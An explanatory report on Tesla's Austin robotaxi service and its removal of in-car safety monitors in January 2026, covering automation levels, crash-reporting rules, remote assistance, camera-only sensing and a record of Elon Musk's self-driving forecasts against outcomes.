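# Tesla's Austin robotaxi rides without a safety monitor in the car

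## What a robotaxi is and what a safety monitor does

A robotaxi is a car that drives itself while carrying paying passengers. A safety monitor is a Tesla employee who rides along and can stop the car or take over. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with a monitor in every car. Seven months later, on January 22, 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that the company had "just started" drives there "with no safety monitor in the car." Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote the same day that only "a few" cars would now run without a monitor, though he expected their share to grow (quoted in Claims Journal, 2026). More than two months later, eWeek's *Not So Autonomous* reported that most of the roughly 50 robotaxis still had a person in the front passenger seat.

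Tesla calls a ride without a monitor in the car "unsupervised." *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years* (Levin, 2026) reported that Musk's post meant passengers now rode alone. The word describes only the inside of the car, so people could still be watching remotely.

### Who responds when the software errs

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5 published by SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers. Levels 2 and 4 matter most here, and the simplest way to tell them apart is by who must respond when something goes wrong.

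A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, but the human is still the driver. Under SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the human watches the road, supervises the system and takes over immediately when necessary. If the software misses a pedestrian stepping off the curb, the driver has to brake. According to a one-page SAE chart (2021), "you are driving" when these features are on, even with your feet off the pedals.

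At Level 4 the system does all the driving within set limits of place, weather and road type, and it also has to cope with its own breakdowns. If a component fails, or the car is about to leave its permitted area, the software must bring the car to what engineers call a minimal risk condition, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and turning on the hazard lights. Anyone inside is a passenger and need not respond. SAE's chart gives a "local driverless taxi" as an example. (Level 3 lies in between: the software drives, but a person must stand ready to take over when it asks.)

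The Level 4 fallback starts when the system detects a fault or reaches a limit. If the software misreads a scene without detecting a problem, the fallback does not start, and with no monitor in the car, there may be nobody to notice the error in time.

A Tesla Model Y can be classified as either a driver-assistance car or an automated one. Tesla sells driver-assistance software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and a Model Y running it is a Level 2 car with a driver responsible for it. In Austin, Tesla reports the same model to the government as a car with an automated driving system, or ADS, the regulators' term for Levels 3 to 5. Two rules allow the same model to be classified both ways.

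SAE levels of driving automation apply to the feature in use, not the vehicle, so one car can have a Level 2 highway feature and a Level 4 parking feature on the same hardware. The manufacturer chooses the level based on what it designed the feature to do, so nobody can work out the level by watching the car drive.

The second comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, which requires companies to report certain crashes. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a system counts as an ADS "regardless of the presence of a safety operator." A prototype also counts if its maker intends the finished product to be an ADS. The Austin cars therefore qualified even when all of them still carried a monitor.

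The ADS label thus describes Tesla's intentions and doesn't measure how well the software drives. It does affect which crashes must be reported. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company must report a Level 2 crash only if someone dies or goes to a hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For an ADS, the company must also report crashes in which a vehicle is towed and those that cause certain property damage, generally $1,000 or more. Federal data can therefore include a scraped bumper on an Austin robotaxi but would not include the same scrape on a customer's car running FSD.

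### Cameras, neural networks and lidar

Tesla's robotaxis use eight cameras to detect their surroundings. Neural networks process the images. Engineers train these programs on examples instead of writing rules for each situation, and Tesla trains its networks largely on driving recorded by its customers' cars. In outline, the networks estimate where the lanes, vehicles and people are and how the vehicles and people are moving, then choose a path. The car's computer turns that path into steering, acceleration and braking, and the process repeats with the next images. The system needs only a fairly coarse navigation map to find a route.

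The cars have no lidar, a sensor that measures distance by sending out a pulse of laser light and timing its reflection. Light travels about 60 meters in 200 billionths of a second, so a pulse that returns after that time has gone out and back to an object 30 meters away. Cameras don't measure distance this way, so Tesla's software has to infer it from cues such as apparent size, perspective and the way objects shift between frames.

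Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, combines cameras with lidar, radar, and three-dimensional street maps accurate to a few centimeters. The extra sensors provide an independent check on the cameras. For example, low sun can wash out a camera image but leaves lidar's laser measurements largely intact. Lidar and detailed maps cost money and take time to deploy, while cameras are cheap and Tesla already fits them to the cars it sells. If cameras alone prove good enough, Tesla can expand with fewer parts and less mapping, but its cars have no second kind of sensor to expose camera errors. During the first months in Austin, the safety monitor provided an independent check by watching the road.

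### Where a human backup can sit

How much a human backup can prevent depends heavily on delay. If the backup reacts one second late at 30 mph, the car travels another 44 feet (13.4 meters), nearly three times the length of a Model Y, before braking begins.

Braking then adds a distance of v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration. At 30 mph, braking hard on dry pavement, at about 7 meters per second squared, takes roughly 42 feet. A car that brakes one second late is still going 30 mph when it passes the spot where it would have stopped had it braked immediately.

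A safety monitor in the driver's seat has a full view of the road and can use the mirrors, steering wheel and both pedals. An attentive monitor can brake or swerve within about a second, or sooner if already expecting trouble. Tesla uses this arrangement for its ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its known weakness is that people are poor at paying attention to a machine that almost always gets things right.

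Most of Tesla's Austin monitors sat in the passenger seat, where the view ahead is nearly as good as the driver's but the wheel and pedals are out of normal reach. A passage in DSHR's Blog (2026) describes a monitor "who could hit the kill switch," meaning one who could order the car to stop. Pressing a button can be as quick as pressing a brake pedal, but the monitor would have to lean across the car to steer out of danger.

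Stopping the car is often enough to keep it safe, but a car that stops on the tracks at a railroad crossing is still in danger. A month after the Austin launch, Fortune (2025) reported that Elias Martinez of the FSD Community Tracker considered the software nowhere near safe enough to operate without monitors. The evidence was a near-accident in which a car drove toward an oncoming train.

A chase car is a staffed car that follows the robotaxi. Tesla used chase cars in January 2026, according to The Drive's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin Without Safety Monitors Are Accompanied by Cars* (2026). The crew can see the surrounding traffic, but the robotaxi may block their view of what is directly in front of it. They usually notice an error only after the robotaxi has begun to move wrongly. They cannot reach its brakes, so they would have to send any stop command wirelessly. They are better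 placed to deal with the aftermath, such as a stalled car or a worried passenger.

A person at a remote desk sees what the car's cameras transmit over a mobile network, with a slight delay. Companies differ widely in what they let that person do. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice and the car still drives itself. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes such a system for the driverless-truck company Aurora, whose software acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. In remote driving, the person steers and moves the car directly. SAE (2021) classifies a car as Level 3 if a remote worker steers it through a passing maneuver, and as Level 4 if the worker sends instructions and the car carries out the maneuver itself.

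Network delay adds to a remote driver's reaction time. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for the company's US centers and 250 for those abroad. Before a car could brake on a remote driver's command, the picture would have to reach the driver, the driver would have to react, and the command would have to travel back. With a one-second reaction and 150 milliseconds each way, a car at 30 mph goes 57 feet before it starts to slow. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla gave the senator no figure for its own network.

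Neither company presents its remote staff as a defense against sudden collisions. Waymo's agents answer requests from the car and do not watch it continuously. Tesla wrote in its reply to the same Senate inquiry that its operators connect only when the car or a rider asks for help, and can take direct control only at 2 mph or less.

Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has explained why this kind of help cannot replace a monitor. He told AutoVision News, in *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, that remote assistance keeps cars available for service while the vehicle remains responsible for safety. Frequent requests for help may be expensive, but they are not in themselves a sign of danger. The danger arises when a car's software fails to recognize a problem and so doesn't request help. A monitor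 in the car can act on that error without waiting for a request.

A company could perhaps have remote staff watch every car continuously instead, but there was little established practice to follow. SAE's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) covers only test drivers inside the vehicle, because SAE judged that too little was known about remote ones to offer even preliminary advice.

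### Why taking the monitor out matters

While a monitor is aboard, the crash record reflects the combined performance of the software and the human. As a hypothetical example, if the software made a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the monitor caught nine out of ten, there would be one crash per 100,000 miles. Without the monitor, the crash rate would be ten times higher if nothing else changed. Predicting the safety of unmonitored rides therefore requires knowing how often monitors stepped in, as well as how often the cars crashed. At least the number of crashes was public. Claims Journal noted that Tesla had told regulators of eight in Austin over six months of 2025.

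The monitor is also a large part of the cost of a ride. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour and two rides an hour, one employee per car adds $10 to each ride, and a robotaxi saves little or nothing over a taxi with a driver. A remote worker can cover many cars. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that it had about 70 remote agents on duty for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. At the same assumed wage and number of rides, they add about 23 cents to each ride. This somewhat understates Waymo's staffing costs, since not every car is on the road at once and the company employs many other people to look after the fleet. But the difference is big enough to decide whether the business can work. A chase car needs at least one employee and a second vehicle, so Tesla saves nothing by moving the monitor from the passenger seat to the car behind.

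Removing the monitor is a more convincing sign of a company's confidence than a forecast, because the company accepts that some mistakes will go uncorrected, in public and with a customer in the back seat. The rides are much weaker as evidence of safety, particularly when only a few cars are involved and the company chooses where and when they drive. Under a standard statistical rule, n miles without a crash show with 95 percent confidence only that the true crash rate is below about 3/n. To show that a system crashes less than once in 500,000 miles, a company would need 1.5 million miles without a crash, which would take ten cars driving 150 miles a day 1,000 days. A few weeks of rides in a handful of cars could reveal serious problems with the software, but that would be too little driving to establish that it was safe.

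## 2016 to 2025: Musk's forecasts of driverless Teslas

Musk had been forecasting self-driving cars for more than twelve years when Tesla removed the first safety monitors. Dennin (2019) compiled the early forecasts in *Tesla Autonomy Day*. In September 2013 Musk told the Financial Times that Tesla should be able to automate 90 percent of miles within three years. At a shareholder meeting in June 2015 he expected full self-driving by June 2018, and that December he told Fortune that complete autonomy was about two years away. The predicted wait mostly got shorter after that, from about a year in November 2018 to five months in January 2025 and three weeks in December 2025.

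### The hardware claim of 2016

On October 19, 2016, Tesla announced on its blog that all the cars it was producing had "full self-driving hardware." CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016) reproduced the post. Musk told reporters on a press call that day, according to The Drive, that the hardware was capable of Level 5 autonomy, the top of the SAE scale, at which software can drive anywhere a person could. The cars could not yet do this. Ferris (2016), in *All Tesla vehicles being produced now have full self-driving hardware*, reported Musk as saying that Tesla still had to validate the software and win regulatory approval. A buyer could reasonably conclude that the car would need no new parts.

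The hardware claim had no deadline, because it described cars already leaving the factory. Musk did set a deadline for a demonstration, a fully autonomous drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but Tesla missed it. In February 2018 he told investors the drive could probably happen in three months, or six at most. On the last day of 2025, *Tesla's Big Robotaxi Promises Fall Flat As 2025 Comes To A Close* (Stumpf, 2025) still listed the drive among the things Tesla had not delivered.

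The hardware claim took nearly ten years to settle. Tesla moved to a faster computer, Hardware 3, in early 2019 and to Hardware 4 in 2023. In January 2025 an investor asked whether Hardware 3 cars would need an upgrade, and Musk replied that Tesla would have to replace the computers in those cars for everyone who had bought FSD. He called the job "painful and difficult" and said he was "kind of glad" that few people had bought the package, according to the transcript in *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus* (Steiner, 2025).

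In April 2026 Musk conceded that Hardware 3 cars could not drive unsupervised. He cited their limited memory bandwidth, the rate at which a computer can move data in and out of its memory. Electrek (2026) reported that Hardware 3 has one eighth the memory bandwidth of Hardware 4. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reported that millions of cars were affected and that their cameras were also inadequate. Cars built in 2016 had an even older, slower computer, so by Musk's own account the original claim was wrong.

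### A million robotaxis by 2020

On April 22, 2019, at an investor event called Autonomy Day, Musk predicted that "next year for sure" Tesla would have "over a million robo taxis on the road." According to Dennin, Musk expected the software to be "feature-complete" by the end of 2019, meaning that it would attempt every part of driving, though not necessarily well. He expected Tesla to be confident by the second quarter of 2020 that nobody in the car needed to watch the road, and regulators in at least some places to agree by the end of that year.

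Transport Topics' *CEO Elon Musk Makes Self-Driving Technology Tesla's Costly New Calling* reported the forecast as a million Teslas able to drive themselves by the middle of 2020, which customers could then add to a shared network. Tesla would take 20 to 30 percent of the revenue from the owners' cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019). The company estimated a gross profit of $30,000 per car per year. When someone asked where some of the earnings figures came from, Musk answered, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there."

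This plan helps explain why Musk's targets were so large and why he missed them by so much. If a software update can turn every recent Tesla into a robotaxi, the number of robotaxis stays at zero until the software is good enough, then jumps to the size of the fleet. By the end of 2020, Tesla had plenty of cars but no robotaxis, because the software wasn't ready. Musk still reasoned this way in October 2025, when he told investors that Tesla had millions of cars on the road that would become self-driving "with a software update."

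In January 2021, weeks after the deadline for the million robotaxis, Musk told investors he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year, Insurance Journal (2021) reported. On March 9, officials at California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Tesla about such claims, and CJ Moore, a director of Autopilot software, answered for the company. Miguel Acosta, the head of the department's autonomous vehicles branch, wrote in a memo, "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ" (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability*, 2021). Acosta added that Tesla was at Level 2 and that its pilot program for driving on city streets had 824 cars, 753 of them with employees.

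The memo is unusual evidence because it records what a Tesla engineer told a regulator in private while Musk was telling investors something else. FSD still needed an attentive driver at the end of 2021. Musk made similar year-end forecasts in 2022 and 2023. On a call in July 2023, he added, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time."

### Austin in June, and the targets for the end of 2025

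On January 29, 2025, Musk told investors that Tesla would launch "unsupervised, no one in the car, full self-driving in Austin in June," as a paid service. Mathews (2025) noted in *Elon Musk says Tesla paid robotaxi service launching in Austin in June* that this was far sooner than analysts and industry insiders had thought realistic. Musk also said he was "very confident" of reaching several other American cities by the end of the year, and he expected to include California. As evidence, he cited Tesla's Fremont factory, where new cars drove themselves from the production line to a parking spot thousands of times a day. These were short trips on the company's own site, where driving is much easier than in city traffic.

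Tesla opened the Austin service on June 22, 2025, charging a flat $4.20 a ride (Condon, 2025, *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee*). Musk had correctly forecast the city and month, but every car carried a safety monitor. A month later, Tesla still had not told investors when it would stop needing the monitors (Fortune, 2025).

On the July 23 earnings call, Musk raised his target for coverage, predicting autonomous ride-hailing for "probably half the population of the U.S." by the end of the year. Michigan Public's *Tesla profits slide 16%, despite Elon Musk's pivot back to his companies* (2025) reported that he then qualified this as a goal subject to regulatory approval. According to Stumpf, Musk also forecast on the call that unsupervised FSD would come to customers' own cars by year-end.

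By the next call, on October 22, the coverage target had shrunk to about eight to ten metropolitan areas, including places in Nevada, Florida and Arizona. The Motley Fool's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) also shows Musk giving two different forecasts for removing the monitors in one answer. He first expected "no safety drivers in at least large parts of Austin" by the end of the year, then in the next sentence said "at least parts of Austin" and "within a few months."

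Nine days later the *All-In* podcast released an interview in which Musk predicted a fleet of probably 500 or more cars in greater Austin and 1,000 or more in the Bay Area by year-end. Electrek (2025), often critical of Musk, and Teslarati's *Tesla to ramp to 500 Robotaxis in Austin, 1,000 in Bay Area*, from a site friendly to Tesla, reported the same figures. Within weeks he predicted only that the Austin fleet "should roughly double next month."

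The Austin fleet did not double. The independent website Robotaxi Tracker, which estimates the active fleet from app data and riders' reports, counted 29 cars there in November and 31 in mid-December, according to Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Robotaxis Without Safety Monitors Are Now Testing* (2025). At year's end, Stumpf cited an estimate of about three dozen cars in Austin, or 7 percent of the target, and put the Bay Area fleet below 150.

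In December Musk said monitors would be gone in "about three weeks," according to Electrek's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk claims driverless Robotaxis coming to Austin*. On December 14 he confirmed that Tesla was testing cars in Austin with nobody inside. Jalopnik reported that people who then ordered rides to check still found a monitor in the car, and Stumpf reported that monitors were still in the cars on December 31.

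### Half the population in numbers

The United States has about 340 million people, so Musk's July target was about 170 million. At the end of 2025 Tesla offered rides in two places, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. In round figures, metropolitan Austin has 2.5 million residents and the Bay Area 7.7 million. Counting all of them gives

(2.5 + 7.7) / 340 = 3 percent of the population.

This figure favors Tesla because it includes people who lived outside the mapped zones where the cars accepted trips, as well as the Bay Area, where a Tesla employee sat behind the wheel. Austin alone comes to 0.7 percent. If "autonomous" means a ride with no employee in the car, the figure is zero, as reported in CleanTechnica's sarcastically titled *Tesla Robotaxis Now Cover 50% of the USA* (2026).

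Musk had also named Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Miami and Las Vegas as future locations. Stumpf put the population of all seven places at 15.25 million, or about 4.5 percent of the country. He did not explain where he drew the boundaries, and counting whole metropolitan areas would give closer to 40 million, or 12 percent. Tesla would therefore have missed the target by a wide margin even if regulators had let it open in every city on its list and it had done so.

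### January 22, 2026 against the forecasts

| Made | Claim | Deadline | True at the deadline | On January 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2016, blog post | All new Teslas have the hardware for full self-driving | Immediate | No Tesla could drive unsupervised | Unmet |
| October 19, 2016, press call | Autonomous drive from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | No such drive | Unmet |
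| April 22, 2019, Autonomy Day | Over a million robotaxis | End of 2020 | None | A few cars, five years late |
| January 2021, earnings call | Car drives itself more reliably than a human | End of 2021 | Level 2, with a driver responsible | Unmet in customers' cars |
| January 29, 2025, earnings call | Paid rides in Austin with no one in the car | June 2025 | Paid rides with a monitor in every car | Met in a few cars, almost seven months late |
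| January 29, 2025, earnings call | Unsupervised driving in several other US cities | End of 2025 | None | Unmet |
| July 23, 2025, earnings call | Autonomous rides for half the US population | End of 2025 | At most 3 percent, all with an employee aboard | Unmet |
| July 23, 2025, earnings call | Unsupervised FSD in customers' cars | End of 2025 | Not available | Unmet |
| October 22, 2025, earnings call | Robotaxis in 8 to 10 metropolitan areas | End of 2025 | Two, both with an employee aboard | Unmet |
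| October 22, 2025, earnings call | No safety drivers in large parts of Austin | End of 2025 | Monitors in the cars open to the public | Begun three weeks late, in a few cars |
| October 31, 2025, podcast | 500 cars in Austin, 1,000 in the Bay Area | End of 2025 | About 36, and fewer than 150 | Unmet |

Of Musk's forecasts, Tesla came closest on January 22 to fulfilling the one from a year earlier, for rides in Austin with nobody from the company in the car. The looser of his two October statements was also fairly accurate, since the rides began three months later to the day. But he had spoken of "no safety drivers at all" in parts of the city, and the unsupervised cars ran alongside others that still had monitors, as Levin reported, so a rider could get either kind.

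In 2019, Musk predicted that Tesla robotaxis would exist in 2020 and that there would be more than a million of them. The first prediction came true just over five years late, but Tesla had only a few such cars, not a million. The January rides did not fulfill his forecasts about other cities, fleet size or customers' cars. In February, Electrek (2026) still counted only about 42 cars in Austin.

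### Conditions, admissions and late delivery

Musk rarely made forecasts without conditions. He mentioned regulatory approval in 2016, in 2019 and on both the July and October calls in 2025. But approval explains little of what happened in California. On the day of the first unmonitored Austin rides, Bloomberg's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026) reported that Tesla had yet to apply for a permit to test in California without safety drivers. Musk attributed the slow pace in Austin to caution. He told investors in October that Tesla meant to be "actually paranoid," because a single accident would make headlines worldwide.

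In July 2026 Tesla's executives gave different reasons for the slow growth, according to CTV News (2026). Lars Moravy, the head of vehicle engineering, cited rules that vary from city to city. Vaibhav Taneja, the chief financial officer, spoke of "kinks" in the software and the operations. Musk had told investors in January 2025 that regulation, not technical capability, would be the limit.

The need for reliability is a better defense of Musk's missed forecast than regulation. In January 2025 he said the cars had to be "way safer than human" and that Tesla would start cautiously. Tesla deserves credit for keeping the monitors in June 2025, since missing the date was more responsible than removing them too soon. But this doesn't excuse the forecast. Predicting that the cars would be ready for unmonitored rides in June mainly meant predicting how reliable they would be by then, so if unreliability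 excused the miss, the forecast could never have been wrong.

Musk has also been fairly open about his record. "Sometimes I'm not on time," he said at Autonomy Day, "but I get it done." On a call in January 2025 he noted that people compared him to the boy who cried wolf, and insisted that this time there was a wolf. He also said Tesla had finished some projects early, such as its Shanghai factory. It is hard for investors to know how much to allow for his optimism. The forecasts that Tesla partly met were between three weeks and five years late, and Musk said on the January call that his new predictions would be "pretty accurate." In September 2024 a judge dismissed investors' fraud suit over his self-driving timelines, accepting Tesla's argument that his statements were "corporate puffery," or vague optimism.

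Some coverage credits Musk with delivering on his promises, even if late. Levin called the January rides a few years late but "a huge milestone." The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Tesla's plans for Robotaxi dominance hit major snag in Austin* took a similar view of Musk's career, listing broken promises such as a $40,000 Cybertruck beside kept ones such as the budget Model 3. This view is fair for the Austin rides, since Tesla set out to carry passengers in camera-only cars with no employee aboard and eventually did.

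Critics respond that most of the 2025 forecasts were too far off to count as late. Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) called the gap between Musk's robotaxi statements and the results "vast," even by his standards. Elluswamy argued in July 2026 that robotaxi miles were growing exponentially and that outsiders find the early part of such a curve hard to grasp. The number of cars supports his argument less. Going from three dozen cars to 500 takes fewer than four doublings, but according to Insurance Journal, Tesla had only 59 cars across three Texas cities by June 2026, less than one doubling.

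CleanTechnica's *Tesla vs. Waymo Continued, & Elon Musk's Big 2025 Robotaxi Rollout Miss* (2025) asked how Musk could be so consistently wrong about the subject he should know best. The 2021 memo gives that question more weight because at least one senior Tesla engineer had a more accurate view at the time. The memo does not show what Musk believed, or whether his engineers disagreed with him in 2025.

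Customers paid thousands of dollars for FSD on cars that cannot run it unsupervised, so Tesla's claim about the hardware was wrong, not just late. Some of these customers have waited as long as seven years. In April 2026 Tesla offered them a discounted trade-in or a retrofit with a new computer and cameras. Musk said the retrofits would need small factories in major cities, but Quartz (2026) noted that he did not say when, or whether, Tesla would build them. Three months later, Electrek's *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD* (2026) reported that Musk had not committed to the upgrades when an analyst asked whether they were still the plan.

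## June to December 2025: the Austin service with a monitor in every car

Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin on Sunday, June 22, 2025, with rules that excluded the hardest driving. A month earlier, *Questions swirl as Tesla nears Austin launch day* (Mathews, 2025) reported that Musk planned to start with 10 to 20 Model Ys and a remote team to help any that got stuck. Tesla did not publish how many cars it was using at the launch. A Reuters report in Carrier Management (2025) gave about 10 to 20, and Fortune (2025) gave 10 or 12.

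Only invited riders could book. Most were Tesla-friendly influencers who had traveled to Austin for the launch, according to Hetzner (2025) in *Tesla robotaxi finally launches but hiccups include long wait times*. The cars ran from 6 a.m. to midnight, and Tesla warned that bad weather could interrupt the service (Dataconomy, 2025). Juurikas (2025), in *Tesla robotaxi roundup*, put the service area at about 20 square miles. The area excluded airports, according to Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas*, and the cars avoided highways and complex intersections.

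The first day started about two hours late. The app was late too, so the monitors had to check riders' IDs by hand. TechRadar's *Tesla's robotaxi rollout is already under investigation* reported that they were otherwise told to keep quiet. Riders could not change the pickup spot, and one pair walked about a quarter of a mile to their car. Elluswamy posted a picture of Tesla's command center with a screen showing 112 rides and 499 miles, or about 4.5 miles per ride.

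### The monitor's seat and controls

The monitor sat in the front passenger seat, and the driver's seat was empty. The car's touchscreen had a button to pull over and another to stop in the lane. In one early video, a robotaxi was turning toward its drop-off point when a UPS truck began backing into the same spot, and the monitor tapped "Stop In Lane," according to Futurism. AutoGuide's *Tesla Robotaxis Are Officially On The Loose In Texas* instead described a button that the monitor holds and noted that Tesla had not explained exactly what monitors could control.

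Opening a door was another possible way to stop the car. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), a guide for police and fire crews dated August 21, lists opening a door or unbuckling a seat belt among the actions that should make a robotaxi park.

None of these controls let the monitor steer. In a video by ARK Invest, a Tesla shareholder, the software could not complete a left turn into a parking lot. The monitor got out in the middle of the road, moved to the driver's seat and made the turn by hand, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else*.

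Electrek (2025) argued that Tesla put the monitor in the passenger seat purely for appearances and that this made the cars less safe. The safety claim is hard to dispute, but the motive is a guess. An empty driver's seat also has some value in a test, because nobody can correct the car with a light touch on the wheel, and takeovers from inside the car are easy to see.

On September 1 Tesla began taking riders onto highways, and for those trips it moved the monitor to the driver's seat. Tesla called the change a "self-imposed cautious first step" that applied only to trips with highway driving, Asianet Newsable reported. A new Texas law on automated driving took effect the same day, and Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat* suggested that Tesla moved the monitor because of it. Electrek reasoned that a person in the driver's seat would make the service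 a Level 2 system again, exempt from the law's requirements for driverless cars. Gizmodo also read the move as a concession to regulators.

The shared date fits both explanations. But moving the monitor does not change a system's SAE level, which weakens Electrek's explanation. That explanation also doesn't account for why Tesla kept monitors in the passenger seat on other trips. Molla's *Tesla Robotaxi waitlist now open to all* still described the Austin monitors as sitting in the passenger seat that week.

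Tesla's own guide gives Electrek some support. According to the August version, nobody sits in the driver's seat when a robotaxi is in autonomous mode. On a strict reading, the highway trips were therefore not autonomous.

### Errors on video

Riders filmed and livestreamed their trips, so the software's errors quickly became public. The best-known error happened while Rob Maurer, an investor and former podcaster, was riding. His car entered an intersection in a left-turn-only lane. The steering wheel jerked back and forth, and the car went straight ahead into a lane meant for oncoming traffic. It stayed there for about 6 seconds according to Carrier Management, or 10 according to AP News' *Musk's 'robotaxis' draw regulatory scrutiny after video shows one driving* (2025). The driver behind honked. Nobody was coming the other way, and Maurer said he had not felt uncomfortable. Engadget's *Tesla's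 first robotaxi rides are already running into a few bumps* (2025) reported that the monitor did not appear to do anything, and left open whether the car had corrected itself or had remote help.

The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Robotaxi videos show speeding, driving into wrong lane* (2025) described other videos in which one car reached 35 mph shortly after a 30 mph sign and another drove 39 mph in a 35 mph zone. The rider in the second car approved because the surrounding traffic was moving at that speed.

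Some cars braked unnecessarily. One stopped twice in the road near police vehicles that were parked out of its way with their lights flashing. Another braked hard enough to throw a passenger's belongings to the floor, though no obstruction was visible in the video.

Some drop-offs also went wrong. A car let two riders out at an intersection after they asked to end the trip early. Another stopped in the middle of the road when asked to pull over, and its riders had to speak to remote support twice before it took them where they wanted to go.

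Reuters verified the locations of at least 11 videos that showed problems. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety researcher, said he had not expected so many on the first day. Kara Kockelman, a transportation engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, called it "pretty dangerous" to let people out in the middle of a six-lane road. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Telemetry Insight, told AP News that the software often worked well but made random, dangerous errors. He wanted Tesla to halt the tests in their current form and put trained drivers behind the wheel.

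Alain Kornhauser, a Princeton professor, thought the cars had handled the situations "very well and likely better than even good drivers." He argued that driving more slowly than surrounding traffic would be more dangerous. Dan Ives, a Wedbush analyst who recommends Tesla's stock, called the test a "huge success" and expected Tesla to fix any problems.

Kornhauser was judging how the cars coped, while Koopman was struck by how many errors they had made so soon. The frequency of errors is the better guide to what would happen without monitors, because a car that strays into an oncoming lane often enough will eventually encounter oncoming traffic.

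To estimate how common the errors were, the journalist Timothy B. Lee watched more than 16 hours of driving across nearly 100 rides for Understanding AI's *What I learned watching 78 videos from Tesla's Austin robotaxis*. He counted eight fairly minor mistakes and concluded that Tesla had not begun the tests too soon. If the rides averaged 4.5 miles, as they did on the first day, 100 rides would cover about 450 miles, or one mistake every 56 miles.

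The monitor intervened twice in Lee's footage. The first intervention involved the UPS truck, although Lee doubted that the car would have hit it. In the second, a robotaxi's tire touched a car in a parking lot, and the monitor slid over and drove away. Two interventions in 450 miles is one every 225 miles, though two events are too few for a reliable rate. The figure is not far from what customers recorded with the FSD software in their own cars, which was a critical intervention about every 340 miles on the volunteer-run FSD Community Tracker, according to Hetzner (2025), in *‘Elon is gambling’*.

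Lee warned that the videos came from Tesla's supporters and were not a random sample. He also could not tell how much of the driving the software did on its own. A photograph from launch day appeared to show a desk with a steering wheel, which raised the possibility that remote staff sometimes drove the cars.

### NHTSA's questions

NHTSA contacted Tesla about the videos on June 23, the day after the launch. *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla’s Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the agency said it was gathering more information from the company. Jason Turchin, a product liability lawyer, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such contact does not mean NHTSA has opened an investigation, though TechRadar's headline called it one. The agency does not approve new vehicle technology in advance, but it follows up on possible defects and can force a recall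 or impose fines.

Mathews reported that NHTSA had already written to Tesla in May to ask what level of automation the robotaxis would use and whether they drove safely enough. Tesla answered before the launch and reportedly asked the agency to keep its answers confidential. The public therefore had the riders' videos but not Tesla's account of how ready the software was.

### A bigger service area

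Tesla enlarged the service area four times in 2025. The figures for the first three dates below come from TeslaMagz's *Tesla grows Robotaxi service area in Austin* (2025). Tesla North's *Tesla Expands Robotaxi Service Area in Austin Ahead of Public Launch* (2025) reports Tesla's own figure for late August. The last figure is less certain because it comes from a vendor's blog, Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Zone in Austin More Than Doubles in Size* (2026).

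| Date in 2025 | Service area, square miles | Cars, by outside estimates |
|---|---|---|
| June 22 | About 20 | 10 to 20 |
| July 14 | About 42 | About 10 |
| August 3 | About 80 | No figure |
| Late August | 173 | Roughly 30 in early September |
| Late October | About 245 | 29 to 32 in December |

Tesla raised the flat fare from $4.20 to $6.90 with the July expansion. In early September it announced that its app was "now available to all," according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Says Its Robotaxi App Now Open to Public Riders* (2025). This meant that anyone with an iPhone could download the app and join a waitlist. Engadget's *Anyone can now download Tesla's iOS Robotaxi app* (2025) reported that a Business Insider journalist got access after about three hours. On December 11 the service began running around the clock.

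The service area grew about twelvefold while the fleet roughly doubled, so the cars were spread much more thinly. If cars are scattered at random, the average straight-line distance to the nearest one is 1/(2√d), where d is the number of cars per square mile. If every car is on the road and free, that distance is 0.6 miles for 15 cars in 20 square miles and 1.4 miles for 32 cars in 245 square miles.

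### How Robotaxi Tracker counts cars

CleanTechnica's *Tesla Appears to Have 29 Robotaxis in Operation in Austin* (2025) pointed out that Tesla had never disclosed the size of its Austin fleet. Most estimates therefore relied on Robotaxi Tracker, a site run by Ethan McKanna, then a 19-year-old engineering student at Texas A&M.

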